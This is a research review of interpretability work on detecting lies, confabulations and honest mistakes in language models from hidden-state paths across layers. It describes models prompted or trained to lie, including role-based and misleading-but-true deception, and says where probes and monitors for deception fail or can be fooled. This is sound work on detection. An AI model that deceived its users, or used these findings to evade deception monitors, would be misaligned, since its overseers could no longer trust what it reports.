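*The Geometry of Truth* (Mir, 2025) reports an even higher AUROC, 0.96, but we can learn little from it about the natural shape of a path. Mir used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on prewritten true and false statements such as "Water boils at 150°C at sea level". A trained projection maps each layer's hidden state into a new space, and a second projection does the same for an embedding of the statement from a separate language model. Training pushes the two vectors together if the statement is true and apart if it is false. The cosine between them at each layer forms a curve that Mir calls alignment with the truth.

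The embedding represents the statement as written, whether true or false, so the only information about truth comes from the labels. The alignment is in effect the score of a trained classifier, and it separates true from false statements because it was trained to. The measures of the path's shape did not separate the two groups. True and false statements had the same average velocity (0.263) and the same average cosine between successive displacements (0.342).

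Mir reports an AUROC of 0.85 with the final layer alone, so the other layers seem to help. But the figures are hard to reconcile. Balanced accuracy was about 0.73 during validation, whereas the final classifier had a precision and recall of about 0.92. This may be because the second result covers all 1,000 examples, including the 800 that Mir used to train the projections. The alignment values also conflict: the average for true statements is about 0.6 in one place, but near −0.15 in the middle layers in a plot of the same quantity.

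### Paths across tokens

*HD-NDEs* (2025) also describes hallucination detection in terms of paths through a model's internal space, but its paths run through the text from the first token to the last, using each token's hidden state at a single layer, normally the final one. The path could therefore look the same whatever happened in the layers below. Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, likewise follow a probe's score from one generated token to the next as a model reasons.

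The method in *HD-NDEs* fits a differential equation to the sequence. Its simplest form is

dz/dt = f(t, z)

where z is a summary of the text so far and a neural network supplies the rule f for how it changes. Two variants let incoming tokens steer the change or add random noise. A linear classifier then judges the statement from the resulting path. The aim is to catch errors in the middle of a sentence, which a classifier that uses only the last token may miss.

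The experiments used prewritten statements and answers labeled true or false. The gains were largest on pairs that differ by only a few words. With Vicuna-13B on statements about companies, for example, the variant steered by incoming tokens had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for three classifiers that use selected tokens. On question-answering sets where the true and false answers had very different wording, those classifiers did about as well. The steered variant's AUROC varied little with the choice of layer, staying between 0.79 and 0.82 across five layers from the 16th to the last. These results support using more than one token, but the experiments did not test whether combining several layers would help.

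The closely matched pairs may also give a classifier a shortcut. GPT-4o produced the opposite of each original statement with minimal changes, such as turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." If many of the false statements contain an added negation, a classifier with access to every token could learn to detect the negation instead of the falsehood. This shortcut would also work on new topics, so the AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on statements about inventions, after training on the other three topics, doesn't rule it out. A balanced test would need equal numbers of true and false statements with a negation.

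## What does the path look like when a model says what it knows to be false?

The path of a lie starts much like that of an honest answer, then diverges. Researchers can see this by giving a model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. In the middle layers, the hidden states separate true statements from false ones along nearly the same direction under both instructions. In later layers, the direction under the lying instruction turns until it points almost the opposite way.

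### How far the factuality direction turns

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed account of this reversal in *Representations in Motion*, mainly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A typical prompt asks whether "Antananarivo is a name of a country" is true. The model answers "False" with an ordinary system prompt and "True" when instructed to lie. At every layer, the researchers compute a factuality direction for each instruction and take the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when the directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite.

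In the earliest layers, true and false statements have not yet separated. They then form two clusters, and the two directions are roughly parallel. From about layer 9 of 32 the cosine falls, and in the late layers it approaches −1. The rotation score measures this fall:

r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the cosine at a layer in the first half of the model and cⱼ is the cosine at a layer in the second half. If the highest early value is 0.9 and the lowest late value is −0.6, the score is 1.5. A complete reversal gives 2 and no change gives 0. The score doesn't distinguish a sudden turn from a gradual one, so it discards most of the curve's shape.

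To check that the result did not depend on one wording, Yang and colleagues wrote 156 system prompts that tell the model to give false answers, such as "Lie on the following question." They kept only the trials in which the model did as instructed. They also ran three other tasks:

- Sycophancy: the system prompt tells the model to agree with the user, who states a wrong opinion.
- Perspective: Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left. The model has to say which side the plant is on from Bob's point of view, and the direction separates left from right.
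- Hallucination: nothing asks the model to change its answer. The comparison is between questions it reliably gets right and questions it reliably gets wrong.

| Task | Prompts | Average rotation score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Perspective | 20 | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The p-value estimates how often randomly shuffled labels would produce a score at least as high. It matters here because the score uses the highest early cosine and the lowest late one, so random fluctuation alone pushes it above 0. For sycophancy, shuffled labels scored at least as high 63% of the time, so this test doesn't support Yang and colleagues, who count sycophancy among the tasks that show rotation. The user is also always wrong in this design, so every true statement comes with a user who calls it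 false, and the late direction might simply follow the user's words.

In the hallucination task, true and false statements separated less clearly. The hidden states lay along curves instead of forming two clusters, and the cosine showed no consistent change from positive to negative. Yang and colleagues take these results as evidence that hallucinated answers lack a stable representation. The score still beat shuffled labels, though they warn that the cosine means less when no single direction describes the groups well. The control probably doesn't isolate guessing. Someone answering true-or-false questions by tossing a coin would get at least eight out of ten wrong only about 5% of the time, so many of these errors may be consistent mistakes.

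### Earlier evidence of the reversal

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) is an early study of lying in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, a model with 80 layers. It used easy statements that a smaller model from the same family had judged correctly with high confidence. The best lying prompts often brought the large model's accuracy below 5%. Since guessing would give about 50%, the model must have used information about which statements were true to be wrong so consistently.

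Campbell and colleagues trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads when the model was instructed to be honest, then tested them when it was instructed to lie. Before about layer 23, many probes were still about 90% accurate. In later layers, the accuracy of many fell sharply, in some cases to 10%. A probe with 10% accuracy still separates the two groups, but with the labels swapped.

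The researchers then copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying only 46 heads from those layers, less than 1% of the model's total, gave 83% accuracy on statements about science. They had chosen the heads using 50 such statements and one pair of prompts. The effect carried over unevenly to five other topics, where the same heads gave 40% to 72% accuracy.

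A 2024 forum study, *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, divides lying into three stages. In Llama-2-7b-chat, hidden states under the honest and lying instructions separate at about layer 8. True and false statements separate at about layer 13, and soon afterwards the direction between them under the lying instruction rotates away from the direction under the honest one. The study reports the first two stages in 15 models of different sizes. The rotation is missing in Qwen-1.8b-chat, where the two directions stay almost parallel through the final layer. That model never lied when told to, although the study tried only one lying prompt.

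In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared honest, deceptive and neutral instructions using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. For statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features under honest and deceptive instructions moved apart sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those under honest and neutral instructions stayed close.

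Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. Because these worked well under all three instructions, the researchers infer that the model preserves the factual signal and that later layers change which word it outputs. The probes can't establish that order, because the researchers fitted a separate probe for each instruction, and under the deceptive one the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe for truth and a probe for the required answer would therefore have the same boundary and differ only in sign.

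Most of this evidence comes from simple, templated statements. When Long and colleagues plotted hidden states along their two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements about cities separated cleanly, but more varied claims did not. The plot may partly explain this, because those two directions mostly reflect wording in varied sentences, and probes still worked to some extent on these claims. Llama's lies about the varied claims were also less clear-cut. It judged about 75% of them correctly under honest instructions and still judged 30% to 36% correctly when told to be deceptive, compared with 97% and 10% for the simplest statements.

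### Is the reversal more than the answer itself?

Some of the reversal may result from comparing successful lies with honest answers. Suppose a late layer stores only the coming answer, as a vector u for "True" and −u for "False". Under the honest instruction, true statements are at u and false ones at −u, so the factuality direction is 2u. Successful lies swap the answers, so the direction becomes −2u and its cosine with the honest direction is −1. Any model that lies successfully would end this way, whatever its middle layers did. The earlier stage, where a model told to lie still sorts statements as an honest one does, would then be more informative.

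This explanation accounts for Qwen-1.8b-chat, which gave honest answers under both instructions and showed no reversal. It also accounts for the perspective task, where "left" and "right" are swapped. It fits the hallucination task less well. The answers in that task are also the opposite of the truth, so the directions should reverse, but they did not do so consistently, possibly because the known and unknown questions involve different statements, which makes their directions harder to compare.

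Failed lies, in which the model tells the truth despite being told to lie, offer another test. If the late layers only store the answer, the two directions should stay parallel in these cases. Yang and colleagues report an average rotation score of 1.03, lower than for successful lies but well above 0. The result is inconclusive because the average covers only six prompts and noise inflates the score.

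The perspective task shows that rotation is not specific to dishonesty. A monitor that flagged every turn in the direction would also flag a model honestly describing what Bob sees. One of Campbell and colleagues' lying prompts raises the same issue, since it instructs the model to answer "True" when a statement is false and "False" when it is true. A model that follows this rule is using a code that the prompt's writer understands.

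Yang and colleagues also looked for the components behind the rotation. They recorded each attention head's average output during lying and inserted it into honest runs. Only a handful of heads, concentrated in layers 13 to 15, had a large effect on the answer. Inserting the most influential heads together moved both the answer and the factuality direction towards those seen in lying, while inserting the same number of random heads did almost nothing. This suggests that rotation and lying have a common cause, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't directly establish that rotation causes the lie. Testing that would require rotating the direction while leaving the rest of the computation unchanged.

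### Classifying single answers

Rotation describes a group of statements, and one answer has no factuality direction of its own. Yang and colleagues therefore followed individual answers as well. At every layer they projected the hidden state onto three directions:

- from false statements to true ones;
- between trials in which the model follows an honest instruction and trials in which it follows a lying one;
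- between successful and failed lies.

The paths of honest answers, successful lies and failed lies (where the model is told to lie but answers truthfully) start close together and diverge at about layer 9, where the rotation also begins. Failed lies follow successful ones along the direction that separates the instructions, but they follow honest answers along the direction that separates successful lies from failed ones. The path therefore still reflects the instruction to lie when the model's answer is true.

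A logistic regression took the three projections from every layer as input, which is 96 numbers per answer if it used all 32 layers. It correctly classified 90% of answers to new statements, compared with 33% for guessing. When the system prompts were also new, accuracy fell to 77%.

Yang and colleagues also studied implicit lies, in which a role gives the model a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so. In one prompt, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman, and a customer asks whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident. The three classes here are lies told in such a role, honest answers given in such a role, and answers given under an instruction to be honest. The classifier scored 68% on implicit lies when trained on explicit ones, and 76% on explicit lies when trained on implicit ones.

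These accuracies partly reflect how easy it is to recognise the prompt. A classifier that only detected whether the prompt encouraged lying could get every honest control right and guess between the other two classes, scoring 67% if all three classes were the same size. To remove this advantage, the last column of the table gives the accuracy that each overall score implies for answers given under pressure to lie, assuming every honest control was classified correctly. Guessing between lies and honest answers would score 50% in that column.

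| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy over three classes | Implied accuracy under pressure to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit lies | Explicit lies, familiar prompts | 90% | 85% |
| Explicit lies | Explicit lies, new prompts | 77% | 66% |
| Explicit lies | Implicit lies | 68% | 52% |
| Implicit lies | Implicit lies | 82% | 73% |
| Implicit lies | Explicit lies | 76% | 64% |

If the classifier mislabelled some honest controls, the true figures in the last column are higher. Even so, the 68% could come almost entirely from detecting situations that encourage lying, without detecting which models lie in them.

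The classifier also has no class for honest mistakes or confabulations. It would have to label a sincere answer of "Sydney" as an honest answer, a successful lie or a failed lie, and the experiment doesn't show which. The paper and its appendices don't report how well a single layer would do. One late layer might already be enough to identify both the instruction and the coming answer, in which case the rest of the path would add little.

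Results on prompted lies may not carry over to models that learn to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and checked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. For one probe that reads a single layer, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. For a second single-layer probe, which reads the hidden state as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The second probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt rather than training produced the secret about the user's gender, so the training seems to have made detection harder.

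Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A salesman does the same when he truthfully praises a car's paint to distract from its brakes. In such cases, a curve that tracks whether a statement is true might look entirely honest.

### A lie can form before the answer begins

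Yang and colleagues measure the factuality direction at a single token position. Huan and colleagues show in *Can LLMs Lie?* why one position may not be enough. Chat models surround each message with fixed markers, so the same several tokens follow every user question, closing the user's turn and opening the model's.

Huan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia and applied the logit lens at every position. At the question mark, the late layers confidently predicted "Canberra". Two tokens later, among the chat format's fixed markers, the lens showed several wrong answers, including "Sydney" and "Perth". At both positions, the last layer switched to predicting the next marker, as the format requires. The model output a lie, "Melbourne", only at the final position. A curve measured only there could miss the correct answer at the question mark and the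 candidate lies that followed.

The early appearance of an answer does not by itself indicate lying, because Huan and colleagues saw similar rehearsals when the model told the truth. To test whether the markers matter more for lies, they set the output of the feed-forward blocks at the markers' positions to zero for 200 prompts, five layers at a time. Doing so in roughly the first 15 layers made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The same intervention had little effect on honest answers.

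Blocking attention showed that the markers draw on the subject of the question ("Australia") at about layer 10 and on the instruction to lie at about layers 11 and 12. The final position collects the result at about layer 13. This agrees well with Yang and colleagues, who found the most influential heads in layers 13 to 15 of the same model. The corresponding steps happened later in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

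These findings make a flat or uninformative curve at the final token hard to interpret. The true answer may have been present at the question mark, and an earlier token may already have combined the question with the instruction to lie. Measuring the fixed markers as well would take fairly little extra work, since they appear in every prompt, but it would produce several curves instead of one.

Huan and colleagues also compared lies with hallucinations, which they define as wrong answers given with honest intent. In a two-dimensional plot, hallucinations were generally closer to true answers than lies were, and the groups became more distinct in deeper layers. Some of that distance probably comes from the prompts, because true and hallucinated answers followed a request for the correct answer, while lies followed a request for a false one.

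### Can a probe read a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a probe can predict whether a statement is true without measuring what the model believes. This objection applies to all these measurements, because the definition of a knowing falsehood depends on what the model "knows". They trained probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on other topics were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific statements, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such statements, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to just 53% to 60%.

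The choice of layer may explain some of the failure. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes between layers 4 and 10 got negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but those in the middle layers generalised well to negation.

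This matters for the rotation results because Yang and colleagues place the start of the turn in the same model at about layer 9. At that depth, a probe trained on plain statements would rate "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. It seems to detect the mismatch between Paris and Australia but miss the "not". A lying model and an honest one may therefore both start by representing which things belong together, before they represent whether the whole sentence is true. However, the two studies used different prompts, and Poulis and colleagues found that an instruction to assess correctness changes the directions, so the layers in the two studies may not correspond exactly.

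Levinstein and Herrmann raise a deeper objection that fixing negation would not answer. In any set of statements that people can label with confidence, nearly all the true ones will also be commonly believed or easy to verify online, so a probe could learn a property like these instead of truth. Even perfect predictions would not show that the probe had found the model's beliefs. In their analogy, someone makes good stock market forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. A probe could extract accurate predictions from a model in the same way. To count as a belief, the information would also have to play a part in how the model produces its answers.

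One reply is that "knowing" here describes behaviour, so the label does not depend on a probe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) likewise labels lies by comparing the model's answer when it is told to deceive with its usual answer. Researchers can then measure how well a curve predicts the label without claiming that the curve reveals a belief.

The reply works for comparing detectors, but it has a limitation. Levinstein and Herrmann note that everything in a prompt can influence the answer, so no prompt reveals what a model thinks apart from any context. A correct answer to a neutral question therefore can't rule out Smith and colleagues' worry that a model told to lie may simply be playing a part. Some of the lies in *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* do look like role-play. Llama-2-7b-chat called the turtle the fastest mammal and added "*wink wink*", and answers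 from the 70-billion-parameter version sometimes included a note that they were sarcastic, followed by a correction. These answers meet the behavioural definition but would deceive hardly anyone.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Interventions bear most directly on use. Campbell and colleagues restored true answers by copying in attention outputs from an honest run, but those outputs may have carried the correct answer. Huan and colleagues avoided this problem by setting attention heads to zero, which adds no information about the answer. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary errors, so the truth must still have been available from the rest of the computation. This does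 not show that the model used the truth to construct its lie, because removing those heads may simply have stopped the instruction to lie from taking effect.

A model trained to lie may do so even when asked a neutral question, so the behavioural check can fail altogether. Researchers then need other evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets built this way are limited to lies that some method can already expose.

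## Can the curve tell an honest mistake from a confabulation?

Inside the model, a confabulation often looks different from a correct answer, while an honest mistake looks much the same as one. The most detailed evidence comes from Cheang and colleagues, who compared both kinds of error with correct answers at every layer.

An earlier paper, *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024), reached a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers had three Llama 2 models read questions followed by a correct or a false answer. On average, correct answers moved the final hidden state further from its position at the end of the question, which the researchers took as a sign that models are aware of hallucination. But the answers were prewritten. A model that reads that watermelons will grow in your stomach if you eat the seeds may well have learned that this is false, so its reaction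 is weak evidence of how it processes falsehoods that it has learned and would state itself.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 prompts from the public database Wikidata. Each prompt asks for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, as in "The name of the father of [subject] is". Two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed the prompts. To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention from the tokens that name the subject and measured how much the output distribution shifted, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. They call an error associated if the shift is larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

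| Label | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors stand in for honest mistakes here and unassociated errors for confabulations, although failed recalls can end up in either group.

Associated errors are more common for famous people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least viewed group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most viewed group, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up about 29% of that group's errors. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, honest mistakes may be a larger share of the errors they see than of the errors in the full dataset.

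### Following the subject through the layers

Cheang and colleagues start from a three-stage account of factual recall. Early layers add information about the subject to the hidden states of its tokens, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token, and upper layers extract the answer. In LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors resembled correct answers at all three stages.

At the subject's tokens, hidden-state vectors for associated errors were about as long as those for correct answers at every layer. Those for unassociated errors were shorter in nearly all layers, falling to about 0.95 of the correct-answer length in layers 10 to 15. For unassociated errors, the middle-layer attention blocks also added less information about the subject to the last token.

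The effect at the last token was larger. Cheang and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states of different prompts were within each group. In the early layers, the cosine similarity was about 0.9 for all three groups. By layer 25 it had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When little information about the subject reaches the last token, its hidden state presumably still reflects the wording that prompts of the same type share.

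These results fit the prediction that an honest mistake forms much as a correct answer does, and that less happens in a confabulation. But they are averages over groups. Whether a 5% difference in length helps classify a single answer depends on how much lengths vary within each group. The similarity measure compares many prompts, so it gives no curve for a single answer.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) found a related division in Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J. Some errors arose because feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers retrieved too little about the subject. These errors tended to involve obscure subjects and often produced nonsensical answers. In other cases those blocks worked normally, but attention heads in the upper layers failed to pick out the right attribute. These errors could be honest mistakes or failed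 recalls. If the fault lies in the upper layers, a curve from the earlier layers would look normal.

### How well detectors find each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error, and tested two simple scores. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state, last layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
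| Subject's hidden states, three neighbouring layers | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject, all layers | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

With Mistral, the detector that read the last token's hidden state scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. None of the detectors used the shape of a readout's curve, although the attention detector received a value from every layer.

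At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token detector for LLaMA caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, the figures were 60% and 32%. If applied to all of LLaMA's correct answers and associated errors, the detector for associated errors would catch about 845 errors and wrongly flag about 1,125 correct answers.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers unchanged. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

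Cheang and colleagues compared each kind of error only with correct answers, not with the other kind. Since associated errors look so much like correct answers, a detector would probably separate them from unassociated errors fairly well. But this helps mainly when someone already knows the answer is false. Otherwise, an answer with no sign of confabulation could be either correct or an honest mistake.

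The page-view result also makes it unclear what the other detectors measure. Page views contain no information about the model's computation, yet they come within 0.06 of the best detector on unassociated errors, so much of that detector's success might come from recognising obscure people. A fairer test would compare correct and confabulated answers about equally well-known subjects.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) shows that hidden states can detect errors well and still add little to such a baseline. In one of its tasks, an error is an identifier that does not exist in a fixed knowledge base. Knowing only which identifier the answer contained gave an AUROC of 0.98 for a Qwen model. Adding hidden states to a baseline built from the model's outputs raised the AUROC by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, where hidden states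 alone were a weaker detector, adding them helped more, by 0.03 and 0.06.

### Are the results built into the labels?

The attention result follows partly from how the errors were labeled. An error counts as associated if blocking attention from the subject changes the output a lot, so this attention is bound to matter more for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, in which they corrupted the hidden states of either the subject tokens or the last token, one layer at a time. Both interventions strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors much less.

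The test on the subject's tokens is only partly independent of the labels. Those tokens can influence later positions only through attention. If an output barely changes when that route is blocked, it should also barely change when the states at the start of the route are corrupted. This problem is smaller for the last-token test and for the length of the subject's hidden states, which the researchers measured without intervention.

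The labels may also sort errors by confidence. Suppose a model chooses among four names and gives each a probability of 0.25 when attention to the subject is blocked. If it normally gives the top name 0.91 and the others 0.03 each, the divergence is 0.36. If it normally gives the top name 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the divergence is only 0.02. In both cases, the model prefers one name only because it can attend to the subject, but the confident answer is much more likely to pass the threshold.

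The labelling procedure tends to select confident errors, and correct answers are usually confident too. This may partly explain why the answer's probability can't separate associated errors from correct answers. Comparing associated and unassociated errors with the same output probability would show how much of the difference between them remains.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar but smaller gap using different labels. They sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all the samples had the same meaning as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They then trained a small neural network to detect each kind of error from the last token's hidden state, at whichever layer worked best on validation data.

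Across four models and two question sets, the detector's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.06 to 0.14 higher on inconsistent ones. The gap might be smaller here because a model can also repeat a confabulation. Repetition is another sign of confidence, so this study does not resolve the objection about confidence, but it shows that the gap doesn't depend on blocking attention.

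Tan and colleagues also found that larger models don't necessarily make fewer self-consistent errors, the harder kind. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors on science questions became much rarer with size. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

Another model's hidden states can help detect self-consistent errors, which are errors a model repeats. Tan and colleagues gave the question and answer to a second model, trained a detector on its hidden states and combined the two scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 on science questions and from 0.79 to 0.85 on trivia. Different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

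On self-consistent science errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a detector that used the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.83. Detectors that instead used one of two smaller models, each with 3 billion parameters, reached 0.81, although those models only read the answer. This suggests that much of the detectable signal reflects the content of the answer rather than the process that produced it. A curve that showed how an honest mistake arose should outperform another model's reading of the same answer by a wider margin.

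### Errors that rewording can or cannot correct

Rewording a question separates failed recalls from other errors but not honest mistakes from confabulations. Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states to distinguish correct answers, errors despite knowledge, and errors without knowledge. The last group includes any error where the model never gave the right answer when sampled, so it contains both honest mistakes and confabulations. The classifier was about 50% accurate on three of the four kinds of prompt and 60% to 70% accurate on prompts that contained false answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

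The groups differed much more in how often a simple instruction corrected them. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual and precise, which corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowing the answer but only 1% to 3% of the others. The classifier's modest accuracy therefore means that a linear readout of the hidden state captures the distinction poorly, not that the distinction is unimportant.

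Kim and colleagues also group honest mistakes with confabulations in the narrower sense, because they use "confabulation" for any confident error that no tested variation corrects. They call the correctable errors "semantic illusions", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's.

One of the researchers' comparisons may help to divide the persistent errors. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of errors were persistent and confident. When the researchers also told the model it could say "I don't know", this share fell to 4%, while the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A model with no relevant knowledge might use this option, whereas one that has learned a wrong fact would be less likely to. The remaining 4% are therefore plausible honest mistakes. The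 32% may also include honest mistakes, because a single uncertain reply under any tested condition was enough to move an error out of the confident group.

The remaining confident errors were also harder to detect. Seven uncertainty-based methods missed 50% of them on average, compared with 34% of the larger group. The methods differed widely, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction of the difference matches Cheang and colleagues' results.

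Kim and colleagues report that, among these methods, those using internal states caught the largest share of persistent errors and those using the wording of the output caught the smallest. But they did not measure how often each method wrongly flagged correct answers, and a method can catch more errors just by flagging more answers. The advantage of internal states might also come mainly from errors made without relevant knowledge, which were easier to detect in Cheang and colleagues' data. Mixing the two kinds of error can obscure other results too, including the hallucination control in the study of rotating factuality directions.

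### Three failure types in GPT-2

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tried to recover types of failure from hidden states directly, with little success. Korun wrote 15 prompts for each of three types:

- Centre-drift: the prompt gives almost no context, as in "It is", and the model is expected to drift towards generic words.
- Wrong-well convergence: the prompt is ambiguous, as in "She picked up the bat and", and the model is expected to settle confidently on one meaning, possibly the wrong one.
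- Coverage gap: the prompt combines terms that the model has almost certainly never seen together, as in "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene".

Of the three types, the coverage gap is closest to a confabulation, but neither of the others is an honest mistake about a fact. GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times. Korun then used fixed rules to assign each token to a type, based on the length of its last-layer hidden state and its similarity to clusters of other hidden states.

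The rules gave tokens the intended type only 18.5% of the time on average, partly because nearly half the tokens fitted none of the types. Among those that did fit one, the average was about 35%, close to the 33% expected by chance.

Only the length of the hidden states differed consistently. It averaged 237 for coverage gaps, compared with 246 for centre-drift and 244 for wrong-well prompts, and coverage gaps had the shortest hidden states in 19 of the 20 runs. Hidden states for the subjects of unassociated errors in LLaMA were also shorter. But the difference was statistically significant in only four runs for centre-drift and three for wrong-well prompts. All the runs used the same 45 prompts, so their agreement doesn't show that the pattern would hold for new ones. Korun notes that rare or invented words in the coverage-gap prompts might also explain the difference.

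Korun's result is weak evidence against using trajectories to tell errors apart, because Korun measured only the last layer of a small model and did not check whether the generated text was false. In one example, GPT-2 continued "The bank announced record levels of" with "deposits", which fits a sensible reading of "bank".

The study's statistical result applies more widely. When Korun treated every token as an independent observation, differences appeared significant up to 16 times as often as when each prompt counted once. Tokens in the same passage resemble one another, so the 60 depth trajectories from a 60-token answer provide far fewer than 60 independent pieces of evidence.

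### Changing the question

If an honest mistake looks like correct recall in a single run, comparing several runs may reveal more. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) detects errors by changing the input and measuring how much the answer depends on particular keywords. It links this dependence to some associations occurring more often than others in the training data.

Suppose a model answers "Chicago" both when asked where Obama was born and when asked where he taught law. The answer seems to depend much more on the name than on the question, which suggests that a strong association has displaced the correct birthplace. Comparing the two answers could help detect this error without knowledge of the birthplace, but matching answers are only a clue, since some people teach in the city where they were born.

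## What does functional data analysis add?

Functional data analysis is a branch of statistics in which each observation is a whole curve, such as a child's height between the ages of 1 and 18. In a language model, researchers would treat the readings from all layers as samples from one smooth curve over depth. They could then smooth out noise, estimate how fast the curve changes, and align curves whose features fall at different layers. Without these steps, the main methods of functional data analysis reduce to ordinary statistics on a list of readings.

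As of December 2026, nobody appears to have applied functional principal components or a smooth functional classifier to honesty in language models. The closest application is to image classifiers.

### From readings to a smooth curve

The first step is to place the layers on a continuous axis, with layer l of L at depth t = l/L. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) describes the path of hidden states with a differential equation by treating each layer as a short time step. Each layer's weights apply over its own interval of depth, so the path is continuous but its slope can change abruptly at any layer boundary.

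A reading yₗ is then the value of a smooth curve x plus noise:

yₗ = x(l/L) + εₗ

To estimate x, a statistician writes it as a weighted sum of fixed building blocks, x(t) = Σ cₖBₖ(t). A common choice is a spline basis, in which each Bₖ is a short hump made of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at points called knots. The weights cₖ are the ones that minimise

Σ (yₗ − x(l/L))² + λ ∫ x″(t)² dt

The first term measures how far the curve lies from the readings. The second is the roughness penalty, which grows with the curve's bending and is zero for a straight line. With λ near 0, the curve passes through every reading, and with a very large λ it becomes a straight line. Ramsay and Silverman (2005), in *Smoothing functional data with a roughness penalty*, recommend choosing λ by generalised cross-validation, which means minimising

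GCV(λ) = n · SSE/(n − df)²

Here n is the number of readings, SSE is the sum of squared distances between the curve and the readings, and df is the effective number of free parameters. df ranges from 2 for a straight line to n for a curve through every point.

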